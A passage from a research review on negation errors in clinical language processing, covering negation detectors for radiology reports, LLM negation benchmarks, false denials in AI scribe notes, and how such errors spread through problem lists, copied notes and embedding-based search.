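The models failed most clearly on denials written as symbols or shorthand. Gemma 4 missed about 31 of the 169 such denials, and GPT-5.3 Chat missed about five. A BERT model distilled from GPT-5.3 Chat's labels caught only 66% of them, compared with 97% for GPT-5.3 Chat itself. Radiologists at Chi Mei use this style often enough for the test to measure it, and the same models would make more errors at a hospital where radiologists use it more.

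Only 135 of the 19,465 labelled passages had a negation inside a word, and none of those in the test reports contained an alert word. The F1 of 0.974 therefore does not measure performance on words like "nontumoral", or on "unhelmeted", the largest single source of error in the helmet study. There is some reason to expect errors on such words, because *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not".

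The test also had only nine cases of irrelevant speculation, too few to measure performance on it well. GPT-5.3 Chat's recall on them was 0.926, or two misses across three runs.

Both pattern-based classifiers and language models still have trouble judging how certain a finding is. *ClinicalBench* (2026) describes a classifier that uses trigger patterns to sort findings in US hospital records. On 189 mentions labelled by physicians, its F1 for negation was 0.970, but 11 of its 20 errors were findings that the physicians had read as present and the classifier marked as possible because of nearby words such as "likely" or "concerning for". *Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports that language models changed how certain a diagnosis was when they processed clinical text, even when the prompt told them to preserve that certainty.

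### General tests of negation

Researchers outside medicine have tested whether language models understand negation. *This is not a Dataset* (2023) used about 400,000 true and false sentences and found that the models of the time relied on superficial cues. Another 2023 evaluation, summarised in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found that larger models were no better than small ones at noticing a negation, and sometimes worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions.

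*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tests how well models handle the scope of negation. A model is given a sentence from Wikipedia and has to pick its negation from four options. For example, the full negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is that he failed to do at least one of the two. One wrong option negates only part of the sentence, as in "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting". The other two are a different kind of contradiction and a paraphrase.

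Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose the wrong answer about half the time when given no examples, although the prompt spelled out the logical rules. In 66% to 72% of these errors, they chose the partly negated sentence, which has a "not" in the wrong place. Fine-tuning on 3,772 sentences paired with their negations cut the error rate to between 15% and 18%, but most of the remaining errors were still partial negations. The same problem arises in clinical notes whenever a doctor denies one symptom and affirms another in the same sentence. *Thunder-KoNUBench* (Jung, So and colleagues) extended the test to Korean and 47 models, and again found that performance fell under negation.

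Newer commercial models also fail some of these tests. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" into questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", for which any city but Madrid would then be correct. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%.

Yoon and colleagues looked inside several open models to find out why. A "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens those that favour a common alternative, such as "Paris". The model does not first work out the right answer and then exclude it, so the "not" is too weak to displace a very strong original answer. The more confident a model had been in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer.

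This result applies only partly to hospital notes. People rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. In a radiology report, the negation is already in the text, and the model has to report it rather than invent an alternative. The test does show that a model can reliably recall a fact and still mishandle its negation. This matters more when a doctor's question contains a "not", as in "Which of these drugs should this patient not take?"

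Prompt wording changes the results too. Barreto and Jana found in *This is not a Disimprovement* that warning the model about negation, or giving it a suitable role, raised accuracy by up to 3 points overall and up to 25 points on one type of question. Reordering a prompt without changing its meaning also changed the answers.

*Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on a more abstract task, using rules that depend on each other's negation, such as "the light is on if the fan is not on" and "the fan is on if the light is not on". Logicians disagree about what follows from such rules. When the prompt didn't specify a reading, the newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, adopted the same one in all 120 cases, and they answered "cannot be determined" when the rules left the matter open. Three smaller open models had no consistent reading.

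### Whether scale has replaced local validation

The evidence that scale helps is strong for plain denials. With ten examples and no training, GPT-5.3 Chat did about as well as transformers trained on up to 840 labelled reports, which would take a doctor some 25 hours to label. In the 2023 study, NegEx scored 0.921 on the same hospital's reports even after adaptation. Size also helps within a family of models. In Yoon and colleagues' test, the share of answers that changed in response to a "not" rose from 39% to 47% to 63% as Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. OpenAI had released newer models by the time Weng and colleagues' paper appeared, and these could probably score higher than 0.974.

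But GPT-5.3 Chat's score depended on tailoring the prompt to one hospital's reports. A radiologist refined the prompt over six rounds on about 80 of those reports, and the ten examples came from the same collection. The same radiologist had written the original labels, so the prompt and the labels both reflect one person's idea of what counts as a denial. All the reports came from three branches of one institution. Weng and colleagues did not test the models on another hospital's reports, where they expect accuracy to drop because reporting styles differ.

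Hospitals also have reasons to keep simpler systems. In *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System*, Shi and Bucher (2025) note that large models are expensive to run securely and that rules are easy to inspect. They used language models only to help write the rules for a program that detects infections after surgery. The models found 98% to 99% of the relevant passages, but about nine in ten of the passages they selected did not match the annotators' labels.

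Scale has therefore sharply reduced the number of labelled reports a hospital needs to build a detector, but it has not been shown to remove the need for labelled reports to check one. Checking takes much less labelling than training. If a doctor reviews 300 genuine findings and the model has hidden none of them, the true rate of hidden findings is probably below 1%. At the rate estimated for GPT-5.3 Chat at Chi Mei, the same review would turn up about 11 hidden findings. Reports chosen like those in the Chi Mei test contain about one genuine finding each, so at three hours per 100 reports the review would take about nine hours.

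## Negation errors in notes written by AI, 2023 to 2026

In the Chi Mei tests, the radiologist had already written every "no", and the model only had to find it. An AI scribe works from a conversation, so it has to write the "no" itself and select which of the patient's answers belong in the note. *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and other healthcare, points out that this selection takes judgement, while transcription only has to be faithful to what people said.

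### Errors that only a writer can make

Suppose a doctor asks a patient about chest pain, ankle swelling and fainting. Of the three, the patient has only ankle swelling, and nobody mentions fever. An AI scribe's draft could go wrong in four ways.

| In the consultation | In the draft | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The patient denied chest pain | "Reports chest pain" | Reversal |
| The patient reported swollen ankles | "Denies ankle swelling" | Reversal |
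| Nobody mentioned fever | "No fever" | Unsupported denial |
| The patient denied fainting | Nothing about fainting | Omitted denial |

A negation detector can also make reversals, but it can't make an unsupported denial, because it only labels findings that are in the text. Omitted denials are the hardest of these errors to judge. A note that listed every symptom the patient denied would be too long to use, so leaving out a denial of fainting, for example, is an error only if the absence of fainting helped the doctor rule something out.

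Templates probably make unsupported denials more common. AI scribes often fill in an outline with headings such as allergies, smoking and examination. If nobody discussed allergies, the correct entry is a blank or "not discussed". But "no known allergies" is a common entry in finished notes, and language models tend to produce the wording that usually follows a heading. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial with outpatients, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported invented content, including drug allergies, smoking status, blood pressure and living arrangements. Templates ask for these kinds of details.

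### How a scribe loses or adds a "no"

An AI scribe transcribes the audio, works out who said what, summarises the transcript, and sorts the summary under headings. A denial can change at each step, and some denials never reach the scribe.

1. **Before the recording.** Doctors often notice that a sign is absent without saying so. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto, and one described how awkward it was to list for a patient everything they didn't see. If the doctor stays silent, the note lacks a denial that the doctor would once have typed. Interpreters' mistakes can also pass into the note, as *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found.

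2. **Speech recognition.** Patients may answer "uh-uh" instead of "no". *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation*, a systematic review, describes a test on 36 re-enacted consultations from 2021. Google's system got 94.7% of the clinically relevant sounds of this kind wrong and Amazon's got 98.7% wrong, although their error rates for all words were only about 12%. According to *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, the systems mostly deleted or distorted these sounds. If "uh-uh" disappears after a question about chest pain, the transcript contains a question without an answer, and the next step has to guess. Newer systems make fewer errors overall. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Google's NotebookLM got 3.3% of words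 wrong, but its most common error was still to leave a word out.

Speech recognition can also add a "no". *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes an AI scribe that transcribed the name of the heart drug nebivolol as "patient rapporteert geen lol", which means "patient reports no fun".

3. **Speaker labels.** *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that software can attach a doctor's question to the patient. "Chest pain?" from the doctor then looks like a complaint.

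4. **Summary.** The model translates everyday speech into medical terms, which can widen the scope of a denial. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked whether a patient could hear voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with the translation, and it is a fair one. But if the scribe had written "denied hallucinations", it would have covered visual ones that the question left out.

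5. **Template.** Moving a statement to another heading can change who vouches for it. If a patient says on the telephone that a knee isn't swollen, "no swelling" is accurate under the patient's history. Under "examination", it implies that the doctor looked. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, a study of three commercial scribes, found ten remote consultations that a scribe had written up with examination findings, although no examination had taken place.

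### Asgari and colleagues' 450 notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked AI-written notes sentence by sentence and counted false negations as a separate kind of error. The researchers ran 18 experiments with a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, each with a different prompt or workflow. Each experiment used 25 consultation transcripts, nearly all from mock consultations between doctors and actors, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences in total.

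Fifty doctors did the checking, for £5 a note, after passing a test on the method.

1. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript. If the transcript didn't support the sentence, they marked it as a *hallucination*, the usual term for content that a model makes up.
2. They also went through the transcript and marked each clinically relevant sentence that was missing from the note as an omission.
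3. They rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and otherwise as minor.
4. Where the two doctors disagreed, a clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

They found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.47% of the total, and sorted them into four types.

| Type | What the model did | Sentences | Per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Added information that was not in the transcript | 82 | 18 |
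| Negation | Negated a clinically relevant fact | 56 | 12 |
| Contextual | Mixed up unrelated topics | 33 | 7 |
| Causality | Stated a cause that nobody had given | 20 | 4 |

The 56 false negations are 0.43% of all sentences, or one in 232. A note has about 29 sentences, so one false negation occurs for every eight notes. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day would have to find and correct about three a day.

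The negations contradicted what people had said in the consultation and appeared mostly in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what colleagues should do next. Asgari and colleagues considered them the most worrying type of error because a later reader who has only the note may not be able to tell what is true. If a plan read "no antibiotics" after the doctor had prescribed them, a pharmacist or another doctor would need to ask the prescriber.

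The figure of 56 probably leaves out some errors that this reference counts as negation errors. The definition covers cases where the model denies something true. Writing "no fever" when nobody had mentioned fever, or reporting a symptom that the patient had denied, fits the definition of a fabrication better. Denials missing from the notes would be among the 1,712 omissions, of which 286 were major.

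The total also pools good and bad prompts, so it isn't the error rate of any one system. In one experiment, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. Its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of all 191. Another experiment tested whether the model could repair deliberately flawed notes, and in a third, clinicians wrote the notes. One of the best prompts produced three hallucinations in 25 notes. If negations made up the usual share of those, that prompt would produce about one false negation per 28 notes, though this estimate depends on very few errors.

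All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's product, so they had an interest in showing that careful prompting makes AI-written notes safe. But they published their prompts and reported the experiments that went badly.

### Telling the model to record denials

One of the better prompts told GPT-4 to include all the important negations that the doctor had elicited, with "the patient has no fever" as an example. It also told the model to list a medical problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't mention one. The table compares the errors made with this prompt, an earlier prompt, and the workflow that extracted facts first.

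| Errors in 25 notes | Earlier prompt | Prompt with denials and "unknown" | Facts extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

The fall in major hallucinations from four to one could easily be chance. The fall in omissions from 138 to 84 is less likely to be chance, and an instruction to record denials should reduce omissions, because an omitted denial counts as an omission. But the instruction was one of ten style rules in the new prompt, which also had a different template. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement, and the comparison does not show whether false negations became rarer.

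The instruction to write "unknown" is even harder to assess, because both prompts already told the model to write "not mentioned" when the transcript had no information. The new prompt added the "unknown" option only for the status of each problem.

In a second series of experiments, GPT-4 filled in a structured form. Between the first version and the last, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, minor ones from 130 to 54, and hallucinations from 4 to 3. Here too, the rule about negations was one of eleven, and the researchers also changed which problems and headings the model should include. Hallucinations did not visibly increase when the model recorded more denials, but there were too few hallucinations to detect a small increase.

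Both improved prompts include a rule that may encourage unsupported denials: always document whether drug allergies "are present or not". If the doctor never asked about allergies, neither answer is correct, and the model must instead follow a separate instruction to write "not mentioned". A rule with three options (present, denied, not discussed) would avoid this conflict.

### A scribe that can leave a gap

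In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that recorded which medicines a patient takes and could mark information as missing. Ten Australian pharmacists wore camera glasses during simulated interviews, and the scribe filled in fields such as the drug's name, its dose and the patient's allergies. In 100 test interviews it got 2,114 of 2,160 fields right.

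One of the 46 errors was a reversal, in which the scribe recorded the allergies of a patient allergic to prawns as "nil known". One such error in 100 allergy fields is too few to estimate a rate. Doctors write "nil known" for most patients, so a later reader would have no reason to question it.

The researchers then gave the scribe only the audio from the same interviews. Errors rose to 410, mostly because the strength of a medicine was often visible on the packet but nobody read it out. In 358 of these, the scribe marked the field as missing, and in the other 52 it entered something wrong. The scribe usually left a gap when it lacked information, which is encouraging. But most of the gaps were for drug names and strengths, which have no stock entry like "nil known" that a model could use to fill the field.

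### Emergency department summaries

Summarising can reverse a finding even when the source is a doctor's written note and speech recognition plays no part. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 summarise notes from 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department, telling the models not to add information. Two trainee emergency doctors checked every summary against its note.

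| Summaries with at least one error of this kind | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy (contradicts the note) | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination (not in the note) | 42% | 64% |
| Omission of relevant information | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

A reversal contradicts the note, so it counts as an inaccuracy. At least two of GPT-4's ten inaccuracies were reversals. One summary described a HINTS examination as positive when it was negative. HINTS is a set of eye-movement tests that helps doctors distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear problem in a dizzy patient. Another summary reported an abnormal pelvic CT scan as normal. Two more of the ten were close to reversals. GPT-4 recorded a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but the patient never received, and a smoking history for a patient who had never smoked. GPT-4 therefore made two to four reversals in 100 summaries,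 depending on whether those two count.

A senior emergency doctor scored the possible harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7, with 4 as the level for potential permanent harm. All ten inaccuracies scored below 4. The three errors that scored 4 or higher were two omissions and one invented diagnosis, in which GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke although the diagnosis was migraine. The software that anonymised the notes had removed some words, and GPT-4 had filled the gap. Filling such gaps was its most common kind of hallucination, with 15 cases.

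The study probably missed some omitted negative findings. The checkers' list for the physical examination covered positive findings, so they would not have counted a missing "no neck stiffness" as an omission. The 20% of GPT-4 summaries with an omission in that section are therefore little evidence of how often negative findings were left out.

### Commercial scribes

Most tests of the finished products that hospitals and clinics buy do not count negation errors separately. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two popular products. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, and medical residents read the doctor's part aloud while an AI scribe listened. Each script had two readings per product, which gave 44 draft notes. The residents then looked for errors in the drafts, and two reviewers classified the errors.

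They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts, an average of 2.9 per draft.

| Type of error | Product A | Product B | Negation error that would fall under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 | 33 | Omitted denial |
| Addition | 3 | 7 | Unsupported denial |
| Wrong output | 4 | 6 | Reversal |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 | Denial under the wrong heading |

The last column, which is not part of the study, gives a rough upper limit on reversals. The 44 notes had ten wrong outputs, so they contain at most ten reversals. One of the ten outputs was a mix-up over which test used a contrast agent. Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions are the hardest errors for a doctor to notice, because they don't appear on the screen and the doctor has to remember what the patient said, possibly several appointments earlier.

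*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) compared six products on four simulated visits and found that none was consistently free of errors. It counted mistakes in names, numbers, medication and several other categories, but had no category for negation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot in which doctors assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, used four categories: accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. A reversed denial could count as a hallucination there, in the same category as an invented medicine.

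### A 2026 count of reversals in three products

Fox and colleagues did count reversals separately. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and collected 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one known kind of error, and the twelfth looked for any other errors. One of the eleven looked for reversals, where the note presents a denial as a report or a report as a denial.

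The search produced 5,898 possible errors of all kinds that the model rated as important. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 177 of the 565 notes (31%) had at least one. A doctor among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

The search for reversals found 167 candidates, of which 24 were kept, or one for every 24 notes. In one reversal, the patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both.

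The researchers also grouped all 618 findings by their descriptions. These groups can include findings from more than one of the twelve searches, so their counts can't be added to the 24.

- False denials of swelling or redness accounted for 16 findings from four consultations.
- Counselling that never took place and negative history that nobody asked about together accounted for 20 findings from eight consultations. The second part is this reference's unsupported denial.
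- A thumb splint that the doctor had ruled out accounted for 11 findings, all from one consultation. The doctor corrected himself or herself with "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm", and the note recorded the splint as applied.

Fox and colleagues attribute the splint error to the scribe treating a withdrawn proposal as the final decision, so they don't class it as a negation error. Under the definition used here, it is a reversal, because the doctor said "not" and the note records the opposite.

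The figure of one reversal per 24 notes depends heavily on how strict the checkers are. On a sample of the same candidates, Claude Opus 5 accepted 9% when told to reject any candidate it could defensibly refute, and 79% when told to flag what a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Under the second instruction, its acceptance rate ranged from 63% to 94% across the categories with enough cases. At those rates, between 105 and 157 of the 167 possible reversals would count, or roughly one for every four or five notes. The strict count is probably too low, because the two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors.

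The researchers work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so they benefit if buyers worry about scribe errors. They did not name the three products. The scribes had no access to patient records. A scribe with access could copy a known allergy from the record instead of relying on the conversation.

### Notes written by clinicians

Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, so a scribe's error rate means little without a comparison. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written consultation note, and they conclude that their best prompts did better than people. The gap is large for hallucinations, with three in 25 notes for the best prompt. It is smaller for omissions. The prompt that asked for denials and "unknown" left out 3.4 relevant transcript sentences per note, and the best structured form left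 out 2.2. The two studies may not have counted errors in the same way.

The paper's own experiment with clinicians is a fairer test because it applied the same method to both kinds of note. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's. But these clinicians wrote from a transcript, whereas a doctor in a clinic writes from memory, often after the patient has left.

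In other comparisons, people did better than AI. Fox and colleagues cite one by a scribe company that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. They also cite a study in which 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases, without knowing who had written each note. The AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality.

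Checking notes against a recording can be unfair to doctors, particularly for negative findings. A doctor who listens to a patient's chest, hears nothing unusual and types "no wheeze" has recorded a true finding, but if the doctor never said it aloud, a checker with only the transcript will mark it as invented. Some of the hallucinations in the 20% of doctors' notes may be of this kind. An AI scribe that writes "no wheeze" from the same recording has no such observation to support it, though the two notes would read the same.

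## How a negation error reaches a medical decision

If the person who signs a note misses a false denial, the people and other software that later use the record may rely on it. The error can pass from the conversation to the note, then to the patient's problem list, the bill, later summaries and finally a recommendation. Researchers have studied most of these links separately, in different hospitals and with different software, so the full route is inferred.

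The false statement "denies black stools" can change what a doctor prescribes. Black, tarry stools, which doctors call melena, can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, and some common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, can make that bleeding worse.

### From the conversation to the note

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues published *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* in July 2026. They scripted five consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking doctor, including 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three medical students played the patient, the doctor and the interpreter, and the researchers played the recordings to two AI scribes. Scribe A officially supported Spanish, and scribe B used GPT-4o. Two reviewers then checked which errors appeared in the scribes' notes.

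| Interpreter errors | Number in the scripts | Carried into the note by A | Carried into the note by B | Alternative count, A | Alternative count, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) | 9 (45%) | 11 (55%) |
| Omissions | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Substitutions | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Additions | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the patient's words | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| In the doctor's words | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

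In one consultation, the doctor asked in English about black stools and bright red blood. The interpreter asked the patient only about the red blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had denied black stools as well as red blood, probably because they combined the doctor's English question with the patient's "no".

In another, the patient said in Spanish that they didn't hear well and sometimes had ringing in one ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and scribe A added "no other hearing problems". Someone who heard only the English would see this as an unsupported denial, but it reverses what the patient said in Spanish.

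The alternative count excludes these three notes, on the view that the scribes, not the interpreter, invented the denials. Rabotin and colleagues included them in their main count because the interpreter's omission was associated with a change in the record. The notes are wrong under either count, so the choice makes little difference to patient safety.

Relying on the doctor's English also made some notes look better than they should. The doctor recommended Tylenol every six hours, the interpreter said every four, and both scribes wrote six. The researchers counted this as an interpreter error that the scribes did not carry over, but the patient had still heard the wrong interval. Scribe A also used the original Spanish to recover some of what the interpreter left out, including a child's wheezing.

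The study shows that a scribe can record a denial the patient never made, but it gives no useful estimate of how often this happens. Only two of the 20 scripted errors led to such a denial, and the test covered one pair of languages and the August 2025 versions of two products. The researchers had the finished notes but no transcripts, so they could not tell whether the speech recognition or the summary had failed.

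The test did not cover the next step, in which the doctor signs the note without noticing the error, but that step is plausible. A doctor who speaks no Spanish would remember asking about black stools and hearing "no", so even a careful check of the draft against memory would not reveal the error.

### The problem list and the bill

Software was already turning notes into input for other programs 20 years before AI scribes. In *Automation of a problem list using natural language processing*, Meystre and Haug describe a system built for heart patients at a hospital in Salt Lake City. Doctors there kept each patient's list of medical problems by hand, and the lists were usually incomplete and often unused. The new system searched every document added to a patient's record for 80 problems, in four steps:

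1. It split the document into sections and sentences.
2. It found mentions of the problems and labelled each one present or absent. One version used MetaMap to find the terms and NegEx to label them, because MetaMap did not detect negation.
3. It combined the labels. Within a sentence, "present" overrode "absent". Across a document, "absent" overrode "present", unless the absent mention came from the family history.
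4. It proposed the problems labelled present. A clinician accepted or rejected each one and could open the source document with the relevant sentence in red.

Without negation detection, the system would have proposed pneumothorax as a problem for every "no pneumothorax" in a record. Meystre and Haug wanted more than 60% of the proposals to be correct, because clinicians who had to reject too many would find the system slow to use. They also expected an accurate list of the patient's problems to improve decision support, which depends on that information.

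Step 3 sensibly excludes problems that a discharge summary mentions in the patient's history and later says treatment has cured. But under the same rule, a false denial can remove a real problem. Melena, for example, is one of the 80 problems. If a note correctly reports black stools under the patient's history and an invented "denies melena" appears further down, the system would label melena absent and never propose it.

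The clinician's check would not catch a problem wrongly labeled "absent", because it covers only the problems that the system proposes. A problem wrongly labeled "present" does appear on the screen, along with its source sentence. This gap follows from the published design, but nobody has documented a case of it. The paper tested how well the system found sections and sentences, and left the evaluation of its labels for later.

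The link to billing is weaker still. Diagnosis codes mostly describe what a patient has, so a false denial would rarely create one, though it could cause a coder to leave out a code that belongs on the bill. The opposite error, recording a denied condition as present, could add a false code, which is the over-coding that Vincze and colleagues warned about. Meystre and Haug used their hospital's codes only to check what share of its recorded diagnoses the 80 problems covered (64%), so their study provides no evidence that a false denial reaches a bill.

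### Copying old notes into new ones

Electronic records let doctors copy an earlier note into a new one and edit it, a practice known as copying forward. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, every participating clinician said that copying can increase errors in notes, and some admitted forgetting to update text they had copied.

Copying could also help catch an error, because each copy puts the statement in front of another reader. Suppose each reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing that a denial is false. After ten readers, the chance that at least one has noticed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the other 60% of cases, all ten have missed the error, and some may have acted on it.

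The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that each reader has an independent chance of noticing the error. That is reasonable if examining the patient can easily disprove the statement. A doctor who reads "no ankle swelling" and then sees swollen ankles will probably correct the note. "Denies black stools" concerns something only the patient has seen, so a reader would have to ask again, and is less likely to do so when the record already contains an answer. Ten copies of the statement may also look like ten separate denials, even though the patient was never asked.

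Copying also gives an old statement a new date. If a patient starts to pass black stools a week after denying them, a copied "denies black stools" may appear in a note written after the bleeding began. Copying forward therefore probably does more harm than good for denials that nobody can check by looking.

AI scribes may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of a network of emergency departments, found less copied-forward text in notes written with AI, but it did not check whether the notes were accurate. A scribe that drafts each note from a new conversation does not carry over old errors, though any draft can falsely state that the patient denied a symptom.

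### Searching for a condition and finding its denial

Readers depend more on search as a record gets longer. A keyword search for "melena" returns every note with that word, including those that record its absence. Many newer tools search by similarity of meaning instead. A model converts each passage and the user's question into long lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and the tool returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

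Passages on the same subject get similar embeddings, even when one denies what the other asserts. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "Evidence of tumour" with "No evidence of tumour" using three embedding models. The cosine similarities were 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. For "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes", they were 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97.

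In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) measured how this affects search. They took pairs of general passages that differed in a negation and, for each passage, paid people to write a question that only that passage answered. One pair is about nickel coins. In one passage, steel replaced nickel everywhere "except in the United States and Canada", and in the other it replaced nickel there too. A search system got credit for a pair only if it ranked the right passage first for both questions, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time.

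Most systems did worse than guessing because they ranked the same passage higher for both questions. They got one right and one wrong, which earned no credit. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer systems.

| System | How it compares question and passage | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | 25.0% |
| Best embedding model in the 2023 test | Separately | 11.1% |
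| OpenAI's large embedding model | Separately | 22.6% |
| GritLM, the best embedding model in 2025 | Separately | 39.0% |
| MonoT5, the best system in 2023 | Together | 50.6% |
| Jina's multilingual re-ranker | Together | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Together | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Together | 77.3% |

An embedding model summarises each passage before it sees the question, and a "not" has little effect on the summary. Systems that read the question and the passage together handle negation better, but they are too slow to run on a whole archive. Search tools therefore use them as *re-rankers*, which reorder a short list that a faster method has found. They can't recover a note that the faster method missed.

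Training on the NevIR pairs raised one embedding model's score to about 50%, but made it much worse at ordinary search. It favoured passages about the wrong well-known people because it gave less weight to exact names. The training also did not help with questions that exclude something, such as which flowers other than tulips grow in the Netherlands.

More recent embedding models have not solved the problem. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses about 63,000 pairs, made by having a language model reverse one claim in a document. In one document, "the child's WBC count will return to normal" became a statement that the white blood cell count often remains elevated. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, keyword search scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two current embedding models did so in 58% and 56%, close to the 50% expected by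 chance.

These figures show that the embedding models could barely tell the two versions apart. They do not count wrong answers, because the searches were for a topic and both versions were relevant to it. Two people who checked a sample judged that only 90% and 78% of the reversed claims were genuine contradictions. Even so, a tool that passes on only a few passages might include the denial and leave out the note that contradicts it.

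Deliberately finding contradicting evidence is also difficult. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested an elaborate form of embedding search meant to find biomedical evidence against a claim. The search's score was equivalent to ranking the first correct result around 43rd. Filtering the results helped, but the system then found less of the evidence that supported a claim.

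An older solution is to label negation before anyone searches. Medical search systems have long used NegEx and ConText for this, as van den Elsen and colleagues note. *Evaluation of Doc'EDS* describes a French hospital's tool for searching 17.3 million documents, which labels each concept in a document as affirmed or negated. A researcher can ask for documents that affirm a condition at least once and never deny it. This removes most unwanted denials, but a single false denial would also exclude a document that correctly reports the condition, with the same outcome as in the Salt Lake City problem list.

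### Summaries that are faithful to a false note

Hospitals now let doctors ask a language model questions about a patient's record. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested nine models on 508 questions about patients at Stanford, who had a median of 400 notes. In a sample of answers to 50 questions, 99.2% of the stated facts agreed with the record.

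That result is good news about invented content, but a model that repeats "denies black stools" from a false note also counts as faithful, because the researchers compared the answers with the record. A record can't show what the patient was asked.

Omissions were a much bigger problem. The best combination of model and method included 78% of the facts that belonged in the answers. Models did worse on questions that required evidence from several visits, where a contradiction between notes would appear. Asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed two earlier attacks but omitted two later admissions during which the patient's level of lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A doctor who read only that answer might suspect another attack too readily.

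Despite its weakness with negation, embedding search in this study matched or beat the simpler method of giving the model the most recent notes, while using 69% less text. One patient had a history of a bone marrow disease, and a model given the recent notes contradicted itself about whether a biopsy existed. With embedding search, the model found the latest report, which described normal bone marrow. The search only has to retrieve the right notes, because the language model then reads them and can interpret a "no" itself. Cahoon and colleagues attribute some of the failures without search to duplicated text and unclear dates, which copying forward makes worse.

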